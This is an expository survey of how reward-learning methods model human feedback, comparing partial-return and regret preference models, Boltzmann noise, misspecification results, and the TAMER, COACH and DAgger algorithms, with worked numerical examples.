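Most methods that learn from comparisons apply the Boltzmann model to two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and score each segment by adding up its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this sum the partial return and object that it ignores where a segment leads. For example, a car speeding towards a wall has a higher partial return than one that escapes with a scrape, as long as the first car's segment ends before it crashes.

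They propose scoring a segment by its regret, the sum of the value gaps of its actions:

regret(σ) = Σ Δ(sₜ, aₜ)

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

An optimal segment has a regret of zero. Suppose a walker loses 1 point per step until she reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer each half the time. But walking away also leaves her two steps further from the goal, which lowers the value of her position by 2. Walking away therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer walking towards the goal 98% of the time.

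The two models can predict opposite preferences. If the lamp's user compares an hour of reading at level 5 with an hour at level 4, the partial returns are 7 and 6, and the first model gives a 73% probability that the user prefers level 5. The regrets are 2 and 0, because level 5 spoils the film afterwards, and the second model gives an 88% probability that the user prefers level 4.

Regret also leaves out luck, because Q⋆ is an expected value. In He and colleagues' poker example, an onlooker who praises a bad play that turns out well is judging by partial return, while one who judges by regret would criticise it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour and prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes.

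#### What each kind of answer reveals

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the right optimal policies, but that answers based on partial return are not always enough. One of their counterexamples shows why the rate of mistakes matters. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 points half the time and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is slightly better on average, but the safe action would be better if the prize were 9. A person who compares partial returns and never errs prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss whether the prize is 11 or 9, so no one can tell from her answers whether the gamble is worth taking.

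With Boltzmann errors, her answers do contain this information, but extracting it would take a great many of them. She would mistakenly prefer the safe action to the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. Constant errors would not reveal the difference, because they are equally common for both prizes. If she judges by regret, her answers reveal it even if she never errs. With a prize of 11 she prefers the gamble to the safe action even when the gamble loses, and with a prize of 9 she prefers the safe action even when the gamble wins.

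Another counterexample matters more in practice. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons of partial return between segments of equal length. A learner may therefore give the walker +1 per step instead of −1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

#### Evidence from people

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to see which model fits real answers. They taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants then compared pairs of three-move segments. After removing participants who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

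The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% on the answer the person gave, so the advantage is modest. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return did, but with about 180 or more, both did so every time. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without it.

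The experiment supports the claim that people consider where a segment leads, but it cannot show whether they judge decisions or outcomes, because nothing in the van's world happened by chance. Participants also knew the exact value of everything on the map, which made regret easier to judge than it would be in most real tasks.

#### Mistaking regret for reward

Regret takes a lot of computation because every change to the candidate reward function changes the optimal policy, and therefore all the value gaps. Knox and colleagues approximate it by calculating in advance what a fixed set of policies would achieve, then using the best of them for each candidate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which avoids the problem by learning a policy directly from the comparisons. The paper also describes attempts to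 bring people's answers closer to the model the learner assumes, rather than fitting the model to the answers.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a simpler learner assumes that people judge by partial return, though they actually judge by regret. When people compare single actions, the formulas imply that the learner mistakes the negative of the value gap for the reward. The lamp would learn "rewards" of −6, −4, −2, 0 and −2 for the five reading levels, instead of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7. It would still correctly choose level 4. But if the user cancels the film, tired eyes no longer matter and level 5 becomes best. A lamp that had learned the true rewards could work this out, but this lamp would stay at level 4 because its learned rewards already include the effect of tired eyes on the film.

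### How much error to assume

The Boltzmann model requires a value for β, and many methods use 1. Suppose a learner knows that the three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, but not whether A or B is worth 10. The person, whose true β is 1, picks B by mistake. If the learner also assumes β = 1, it gives B a 73% probability of being best. If it assumes β = 5, it gives B 99.3%, although the person makes this mistake more than a quarter of the time.

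Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the choice of β matters by simulating people who gave a robot demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in small grid worlds, with different amounts of error. To estimate β, they asked each simulated person for feedback on four known reward functions, five times each, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. The robot then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the default of 1 and almost as well as the true value.

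In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. A high β makes the learner treat every mistake as strong evidence, while a low β makes it infer less from each choice. The researchers also offer a proof that if the person never errs, no reward function explains her choices better than the true one, for any β. As printed, the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If she picks A from three options whose true values are 10, 9 and 0, values of 10, 0 and 0 explain her choice better for any β above zero. The claim does hold when the candidate reward functions assign the same three values in different orders. Despite the flaw in the proof, the simulations support erring on the low side.

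The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted β reduced the damage from short-sightedness and from attending only to the most intense moments. It didn't help with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a β calibrated on known rewards worked poorly on others. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

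A single β also fits different kinds of feedback poorly, because steering a robot can be much harder than comparing two routes. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls slippery. Fitting a separate β to each kind of feedback helped with demonstrations but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. With so few participants, these results are only suggestive. The method also assumes that people can act on a reward function they are given.

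A learner can overestimate people's options as well as their accuracy. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the example of someone steering a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. She isn't skilled enough to spill less than three quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that she wanted to spill the coffee. They prove that for a person who always picks her best available option, overestimating her options can teach the robot the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst teaches it nothing. Similarly, if A is out of the person's reach in the example with three options, she picks B, and a learner that thinks A was available concludes that B is the best.

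### What a wrong model of the person costs

The learner that fitted a Boltzmann model to constant-error choices still found the best option, and a more general result explains why. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that with unlimited data, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. They also prove that no weaker conditions are enough. Their paper doesn't discuss the constant-error model, but a constant-error chooser meets both conditions as long as she picks the best option more often than any single wrong one.

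Finding the best policy is an easy requirement to meet, as the coin toss example showed. To rank all other policies correctly as well, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes people never make mistakes is worse off, because any misspecification can make even its optimal policies wrong.

Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless need not contradict Ghosal and colleagues, because it assumes unlimited data and a learner that can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward function. After only five pieces of feedback, the learner's confidence, which depends on β, matters a great deal. And when demonstrations and comparisons have different values of β, no single rescaling can correct both.

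#### Small errors in the discount factor

People also differ in how much they care about the future. If the lamp's user thinks only about the next hour, she will usually pick level 5 for reading. A learner that assumes she is planning for the whole evening wrongly concludes that level 5 has the highest total. Skalse and Abate's 2022 results give no guarantee for any standard model when the discount factor is wrong, but Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct policies.

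Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that small errors in the assumptions or data can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5, and arbitrarily small errors in the observed choice probabilities can produce one close to 1.

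The result for choice probabilities is easiest to see with two options whose values differ by 0.001. With β = 1, a person picks the better one 50.025% of the time. If the other option were better by the same amount, she would pick the first 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in measuring her choices can therefore reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how much is at stake, so it counts the reversal as a total failure, even though the person loses only 0.001 in value each time she gets the worse option. The discount result depends on the learner considering every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that narrowing the candidates could remove some of the problem cases, provided that the true reward function is still among them.

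#### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

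They also prove a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual choice probabilities to the model's, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which both the person and the model must satisfy. Roughly, it means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, a more accurate model of the person tightens the bound on the reward error.

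The divergence depends on which chooser is real. If the constant-error chooser is real and the learner uses the Boltzmann model with the true values, D is 1.02, almost all of it because the model gives C a probability near zero. If the Boltzmann chooser is real and the learner uses the constant-error model, D is only 0.19. Wrongly assuming equal errors is therefore the milder mistake in this example. But the guarantee doesn't cover constant errors. A constant-error chooser's probabilities stay the same as the values change, then jump when one option overtakes another, which violates log-concavity.

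Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person improved. They simulated people who misjudged the effects of their actions, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play to this policy. The estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the model got closer to the policy.

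Each of these experiments also had only one unknown to infer, which was the horizontal position of the pad in the game and the size of one reward in the grid worlds. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, which explains much of the disagreement. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between rewards, which can be tiny for two reward functions with opposite rankings and huge for two with the same ranking. The guarantee can also be too loose to help. For five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the person and 0.95 for the model, Hong and colleagues' formula only shows that D is at most 100.

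*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis and provides tools for checking new models of behaviour, but concludes that some misspecification is unavoidable except in very narrow tasks.

### Disagreement that looks like error

With only two options, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the usual model for comparisons of language-model answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) restates its central property, that the log-odds of choosing one option over the other equal the difference in their rewards. The learner therefore infers how much better one option is from how often people go against the majority, which works only if those people are making mistakes.

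People whose choices look like mistakes may want something else. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose option A over option B. If they all share the same values and some make mistakes, the value gap is ln(70 / 30), or 0.85 for β = 1. But the same split could come from 70 people who strongly prefer A and 30 who strongly prefer B, none of whom made a mistake. The learner would then wrongly conclude that everyone slightly prefers A.

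Collecting more comparisons between two options does not solve this problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that such comparisons cannot reveal how preferences are distributed among different types of people. That requires rankings of three or more options.

Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, for example when a different attribute decides each comparison. No reward function can represent this, since it would have to give A a higher number than itself. *Mind the Gap* offers guarantees for learning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with an extra term for how badly the best available reward function fits. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies which reward function a learner obtains from a given set of comparisons, and treats as a separate question whether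 training on it leads to good behaviour.

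## What people's graded feedback measures

Loftin and colleagues doubt that stronger or more frequent reactions mark better actions, because a trainer may be frustrated or may be reacting to how well the agent is doing overall. In either case, the strength and number of her reactions are weak evidence about the action itself. A graded model of her feedback would then fit differences unrelated to the action's value.

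How often trainers react depends on more than the action. In the two volunteer studies with the rat-chasing dog, trainers usually reacted to both right and wrong moves in 93 of 227 sessions (41%). In three later studies with paid participants, they did so in 446 of 519 sessions (86%). This hardly changed when a robot, a snake or an arrow replaced the dog. A learner that counted criticisms would therefore get very different totals from the two groups for the same mistake.

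### TAMER and the fixed rating

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, takes ratings at face value. It assumes that feedback is a fixed function of the state and the action, so that level 3 for reading always deserves about the same number, and it learns this function by regression. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out the original algorithm step by step. If each level of the lamp has its own estimate H(a), a rating f for level a changes that estimate to

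H(a) ← H(a) + α × (f − H(a))

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. TAMER then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the user gives no feedback, the estimates stay as they are.

TAMER uses only the next rating, on the assumption that the trainer has already allowed for an action's consequences. Under that assumption, the ratings should behave like Q⋆. A user who knows that level 5 will tire her eyes should rate it below level 4. If she rates only her comfort while reading, TAMER picks level 5, which spoils the film.

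### The same step after bad, alright and good behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate an action the same way regardless of how the learner behaved before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider from −50 to 50, labeled with rewards such as treats, punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock, and "do nothing" at 0.

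The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog then behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round it took the alright path, whatever it had done before. The table gives people's ratings of its first step in that round.

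| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise it otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. If feedback were a fixed function of state and action, as TAMER assumes, the three groups' average ratings should have been about the same. SABL's feedback probabilities can't explain the difference either, since they depend only on whether the action is the preferred one.

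The learner's past behaviour doesn't explain everything, though. A dog that had been alright all along was doing no worse than usual in the third round, yet participants gave its step an average of −18.3. They may have marked it down because they knew of a shorter path. They may also have been losing patience with a dog making the same mistake for the third time, the kind of frustration Loftin and colleagues had in mind. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

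It also covers only one step in one small maze, and telling people in advance how good the dog was may have encouraged them to compare. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it would not explain a finding from earlier research that Loftin and colleagues cite, that trainers may give feedback more often again when the learner makes mistakes.

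### Praise relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) for the learner's current policy π, is a good model of people's feedback. Their argument compares a bad action, a middling one and the best one. For the reading lamp, these could be levels 1, 3 and 4, with long-run values of 6, 10 and 12. If the lamp almost always picks level 1, its average value is about 6, so level 3 has an advantage of about +4 and should get praise. If the lamp almost always picks level 4, its average value is about 12, so level 3 has an advantage of about −2 and should get criticism. Level 3 is just as comfortable as before, but the user now compares it with a better level.

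By the same reasoning, level 3 has an advantage of 0 if the lamp always picks it. The advantage fits the dog experiment least well here, because it predicts a neutral rating for an alright dog that stays alright. A better description might be that people compare an action partly with the learner's usual behaviour and partly with the best action they know of.

Feedback that follows the advantage is still graded by value. As long as the lamp lights the film well afterwards, a level's advantage equals the average value gap of the lamp's current choices minus that level's own gap. So on any one evening, the ratings of two levels differ by exactly the difference between their gaps. Ratings from different stages of training are harder to compare because the zero point moves as the lamp improves.

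This can mislead TAMER. Suppose the lamp is usually at level 1, and the user gives +4 when it tries level 3. Later the lamp is usually at level 3, and she gives +2 when it tries level 4. TAMER's estimate is now higher for level 3 than for level 4, so the lamp goes back to level 3. The advantage there is 0, so the user has no reason to react, and TAMER learns nothing when she gives no feedback. A user as critical as the participants with the alright dog would eventually get the lamp to leave level 3 by rating level 3 lower.

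### The COACH update

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. An ordinary actor-critic learner has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH the trainer takes over the critic's job. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, each piece of feedback f changes them by

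Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner took, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Common actions get more feedback than rare ones, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this.

Suppose the lamp has one preference score per level and chooses each level with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Every level starts at a probability of 20%, and α is 1. A rating of +1 for level 3 raises its probability to 40% and lowers each of the others to 15%. A rating of +4 raises it to 93%, while a rating of −1 lowers it to 8% and raises each of the others to 23%. COACH's update therefore depends on the size of the feedback but not on the distance between levels, since praise for level 3 lowers the probability of level 2 as much as that of level 5. A designer who wanted neighbouring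 levels to rise together would have to build this into the policy, for example by having those levels share parameters.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum of expected long-run reward if the average feedback has the form

E[f] = Q^π(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. Setting v(s) to V^π(s) gives the advantage, and setting it to 0 gives the action's long-run value under the current policy. The trainer can't see the learner's policy directly, so in practice she has to estimate it by watching.

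The freedom to choose v(s) partly resolves the doubt about mood and overall performance. The lamp's probabilities always add up to 1, so an equal shift in all the ratings for a state cancels out on average. If the user has had a bad day and takes 5 points off every reading level, the updates become noisier, but their average direction stays the same. Frustration distorts learning if it mainly lowers the ratings of one action, such as a mistake the learner keeps repeating. The slider results don't show which kind of shift occurred, because they compare ratings of only one step.

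#### When feedback is something else

Shah and colleagues examined what happens with three kinds of feedback:

- Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the action.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current behaviour.

Policy feedback is the uniform assumption in numerical form, while advantage feedback is graded.

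With reward feedback, the original COACH can converge to the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. In one example, going left brings 4 points and then 10 more a step later, while going right brings 10 points at once. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it favors left whatever γ is.

Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t and credits each piece of feedback to all the actions taken so far in the episode. With reward feedback, its average update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but improvement is still possible). With advantage feedback, crediting earlier actions makes no difference on average, because the advantages of later actions average to zero under the learner's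 own policy.

For policy feedback, the proof treats the ones and zeros as rewards. Only the target policy earns a 1 at every step, so the policy with the highest total reward is the one the trainer wants. E-COACH can therefore, in principle, find the best policy from either uniform or graded feedback, even if the kind of feedback isn't specified.

But the proof for policy feedback assumes that E-COACH gets close to the highest total rather than stopping at a local optimum, and that the feedback goes on forever. The second assumption matters in tasks that end at a goal. Suppose a walker is one step from her goal. Reaching it earns a 1 and ends the walk. If she steps away instead, she gets a 0, then a 1 for stepping back, and can repeat this forever. If the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, pacing forever earns a higher discounted total than reaching the goal. Giving wrong actions −1 instead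 of 0 would remove this loop.

In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback, as did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q⋆ from immediate rewards. TAMER learned well from policy feedback, had difficulty with advantages, and did badly with immediate rewards because it never adds up future ones. However, a program supplied all the feedback. Shah and colleagues note that human trainers don't typically give immediate rewards.

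#### A robot that unlearned its lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH assigned feedback to the action from six steps earlier and, to a lesser extent, to the actions before it. TAMER spread feedback over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

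COACH learned all five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones.

The researchers then set up a case in which praise made TAMER abandon a correct action. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

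TAMER had treated the single reward as evidence that staying was worth less than its estimate. The same thing can happen with the lamp. Suppose TAMER's estimates are 8 for level 4 and 5 for level 3, with α at 0.5. If the user has got used to level 4 and gives it only a mild +1, its estimate falls to 4.5 and the lamp switches to level 3. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

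One of the paper's authors trained the robot, deliberately varying the strength of the feedback and letting it fade as the robot improved, which matches COACH's assumptions. The comparison therefore shows how badly TAMER can go wrong with such feedback, but not how often ordinary trainers would give it.

### Two buttons or eleven points

MacGlashan and colleagues gave people a fine-grained scale but did not check whether they used it consistently. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. They rated 200 clips and were not told that the last 100 repeated the first 100 in the same order. Three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

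The table shows how often people gave a clip the same rating twice. For comparison, the last column gives the agreement expected from someone who picked every answer at random with equal probability.

| Scale | What counts as agreement | People | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | the same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | the same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | at most 1 point apart | 58.2% | 26% |
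| 0 to 10 | at most 2 points apart | 77.7% | 40% |

The researchers conclude that the difference in consistency disappears if small mismatches are allowed. A 7 and an 8 from the same person mean much the same thing, while a 3 and an 8 probably don't. Any scale becomes consistent with enough tolerance, but allowing 2 points doesn't obviously favour the longer scale, because random scores would agree within 2 points less often than random button presses would agree exactly. Real scores cluster, which raises chance agreement somewhat.

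Ratings on the longer scale were more prone to drift. Between the two halves, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores changed their pattern significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 who pressed buttons. Average ratings rose for more than half of the participants in each group, although the robot was doing the same things. People may have come to expect less of it, which would fit the idea that they judge an action against what they are used to. People who gave scores also differed more from each other. On average, a person's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% in the button group. Scoring took hardly any longer, at just under 30 minutes in total for each group.

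More surprisingly, the scores and the buttons did not differ significantly in how well they tracked value. This held whether the researchers correlated each person's feedback with the long-run values that TAMER would use, the advantages that COACH would use, or a simple ranking of the actions.

The task may partly explain this, because it offered little to grade. Each action moved the arm 4 or 5 centimetres in one direction, and most moves took it either towards the button or away from it. The robot's own reward was between 0.4 and 0.5 for moves towards the button and between −0.4 and −0.5 for moves away. When most actions are right or wrong by about the same amount, "good" or "bad" captures nearly all the difference between them.

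#### Correcting each person's scale

To make the scores more useful, the researchers designed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It assumes that each person has a range of scores for behaviour she likes and another for behaviour she dislikes, and it looks for the two ranges in her own ratings:

1. It divides her initial 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group.
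2. It adds each new score to whichever group makes the two groups lie farther apart.
3. If a score could plausibly belong to both groups, it moves borderline scores between them to reduce the overlap.
4. It replaces the score with a positive or negative label, multiplied by a weight that is meant to reflect how clear-cut the score is.

For one user, a 6 might then count as mild criticism, and for another as strong praise. (The printed formula for the weight seems to contain a sign error. For scores that lie between the averages of the two groups, it gives more weight to those closer to the wrong group.)

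The researchers then trained TAMER separately on each person's feedback and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. The possible total reward ranged from −50 to 14. Policies trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on button presses, and 5.1 points more than those trained on scores from which the researchers had only subtracted 5. The longer scale therefore helped only after the correction, since policies trained on the uncorrected scores averaged about a point less than those trained on button presses.

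STEADY also beat two simpler ways of turning scores into "good" and "bad". It scored 5.0 points more than a fixed cut-off at 5 and 6.1 points more than a cut-off at the average of recent scores. This gives some support to the idea that the strength of a rating carries information. But the researchers didn't test STEADY's labels without its weights, so its advantage could also come from separating each person's praise from their criticism more accurately.

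### Ratings from simulated people

Collecting human ratings is slow, so many studies generate them with a program and must decide what the ratings measure. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps in simulated robot and driving tasks. In their main experiments, they divided the range of total discounted rewards into ten equal-width bins and rated each segment by its bin.

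They also explored a version based on the optimality gap, which compares a segment with what an expert would have achieved:

Gap = V_e(start) − (reward in the segment + γ^H × V_e(end))

Here V_e is the long-run reward that a trained expert policy is expected to earn from a state, and H is the segment's length. A smaller gap means a higher rating. If the expert is optimal, the gap is the regret that Knox and colleagues proposed for comparisons, apart from the effects of chance.

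The two methods can rank actions differently. With the reading lamp's rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7, ten equal bins would give levels 1 to 5 ratings of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10. The value gaps of 6, 4, 2, 0 and 2 would give ratings of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 7. Level 4 then ranks highest because the value gaps include the effect of the spoilt film.

In the robot walking tasks, the two versions were nearly the same because the expert's expectations at the start and end of a segment were usually similar. Metz and colleagues found the gap more useful where rewards are rare, as in many Atari games, because most short segments there contain no reward.

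They justify the gap partly by citing MacGlashan and colleagues' evidence that people rate relative to their expectations. But the formula uses the expert's expectations, which stay the same however the learner behaves, so it would give the alright dog's step the same rating after bad, alright and good behaviour. To reproduce the slider results, a simulated trainer would also need an estimate of the learner's current policy.

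#### Adding human error

Metz and colleagues simulate mistakes by drawing each rating from a bell curve centred on the correct rating and cut off at 1 and 10. The standard deviation is 10 × β, where β sets the amount of noise. The most likely errors are therefore ratings next to the correct one. ABLUF makes a similar assumption about praise.

The repeated ratings of the robot arm give a rough idea of a realistic β. If each score had an independent bell-shaped error, the 25% rate of exact matches would imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the 78% rate of matches within 2 points would imply about 1.5. These standard deviations correspond to a β of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, at the low end of the range of 0.1 to 3 that Metz and colleagues consider. The two estimates differ because people's scores contained more large jumps than a single bell curve would produce, perhaps because some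 participants were much less careful than others.

Cutting off the curve also compresses the scale, because errors can only lower a correct rating of 10 and raise a correct rating of 1. With β at 0.5, these ratings average about 6.6 and 4.4, so a nine-point difference shrinks to about two. The good segment still averages higher, but a learner that took the numbers literally would greatly underestimate how much worse the bad segment was.

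In the experiments, noise made the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons less accurate. Rewards learned from descriptions, which give one score to a whole group of similar states and actions, were less affected. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and suggest fitting it to measurements of real people.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares human ratings with simulated ones in a user study. Eight people rated a fixed set of segments from simulated control tasks and generally did not find it difficult. The paper's method, R4, learned a reward function from their ratings and performed nearly as well as it did with simulated ratings.

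According to the study, the human ratings differed from the simulated ones in more than their noise. People often gave different ratings to segments with similar total rewards, which the researchers take as a sign that people care about things the task's reward leaves out. That may be right, but the crowdworkers who rated the robot arm gave the same clip a different score three times out of four. Asking people to rate some segments twice would help separate real preferences from inconsistency.

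## How grading changes the policy that is learned

No matter how a learner interprets people's feedback, it has to turn its conclusions into a policy. That policy can depend on whether the designer penalizes all wrong actions equally or grades the penalty by how bad each action is.

### When the penalty makes no difference

Let c(s, a) be the penalty for taking action a in state s, with c equal to zero for the best action and positive for all others. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest average penalty. The average is zero if a policy takes the best action in every state it encounters, and positive otherwise. The sizes of the penalties therefore don't affect which policy is learned, as long as the learner can represent the best policy and has enough data to find it.

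The two penalties can lead to different policies in four situations:

- The learner has too little data to be sure which action is best. The lamp was in this position after one "bad" at level 1, when the graded feedback model made level 5 the most likely level but a penalty of one point per step favoured level 4.
- The learner can't represent a policy that is right everywhere, so it has to choose where to be wrong.
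- The best action becomes unavailable, and the learner has to choose among the others.
- The learner also pursues another reward and has to decide how much of it to give up to avoid a wrong action.

### Two bends and one parameter

Suppose a robot on the cliff walk comes to two bends that look identical on its camera. At the first, left is correct, and turning right leads to a detour with a penalty of 1. At the second, right is correct, and turning left takes the robot over a ledge, with a penalty of 100. The robot passes each bend once per walk. Its policy has one parameter, θ, the probability of turning left at either bend.

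errors per walk = (1 − θ) + θ = 1

cost per walk = 1 × (1 − θ) + 100 × θ = 1 + 99θ

The number of errors is the same for every θ, so a learner that only counts errors has no basis for choosing between policies. If it picks between always turning left and always turning right by coin toss, its expected penalty is 50.5 per walk. A learner that weights errors by their penalties always turns right, which gives a penalty of 1 per walk.

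Counting errors can also favour the worse policy. If the robot passes the first bend twice per walk, always turning left causes one error and always turning right causes two. The learner that counts errors then turns left and loses 100 instead of 2. The other learner keeps turning right unless the robot passes the first bend more than 100 times per walk. More data would not help in either case, but a camera that could distinguish the bends would remove the problem.

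A penalty graded by action distance would not help here, because each bend has only one wrong turn. The important comparison is between the severity of errors in different states.

### Counting disagreements in DAgger

Imitation learners often have to make this kind of trade-off. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning. A cloned policy learns only from states that the expert visited. Its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. DAgger therefore collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches:

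1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy to imitate the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task with that policy, and the expert names the right action for every state along the way.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 several times, it keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

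In its standard form, DAgger charges 1 for every disagreement with the expert, whatever the consequences. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy's total cost J over T steps then satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε

Here ε is the rate of disagreement in the states the learner visits, and u is the most that a single disagreement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof shows that the learner's extra cost equals the sum of what its individual actions add, then replaces the amount each disagreement adds with u. For the robot at the two bends, the number of errors is always 1 and u is 100, so the bound on the extra cost is 100 for every θ, though the true extra cost ranges from 1 to 100.

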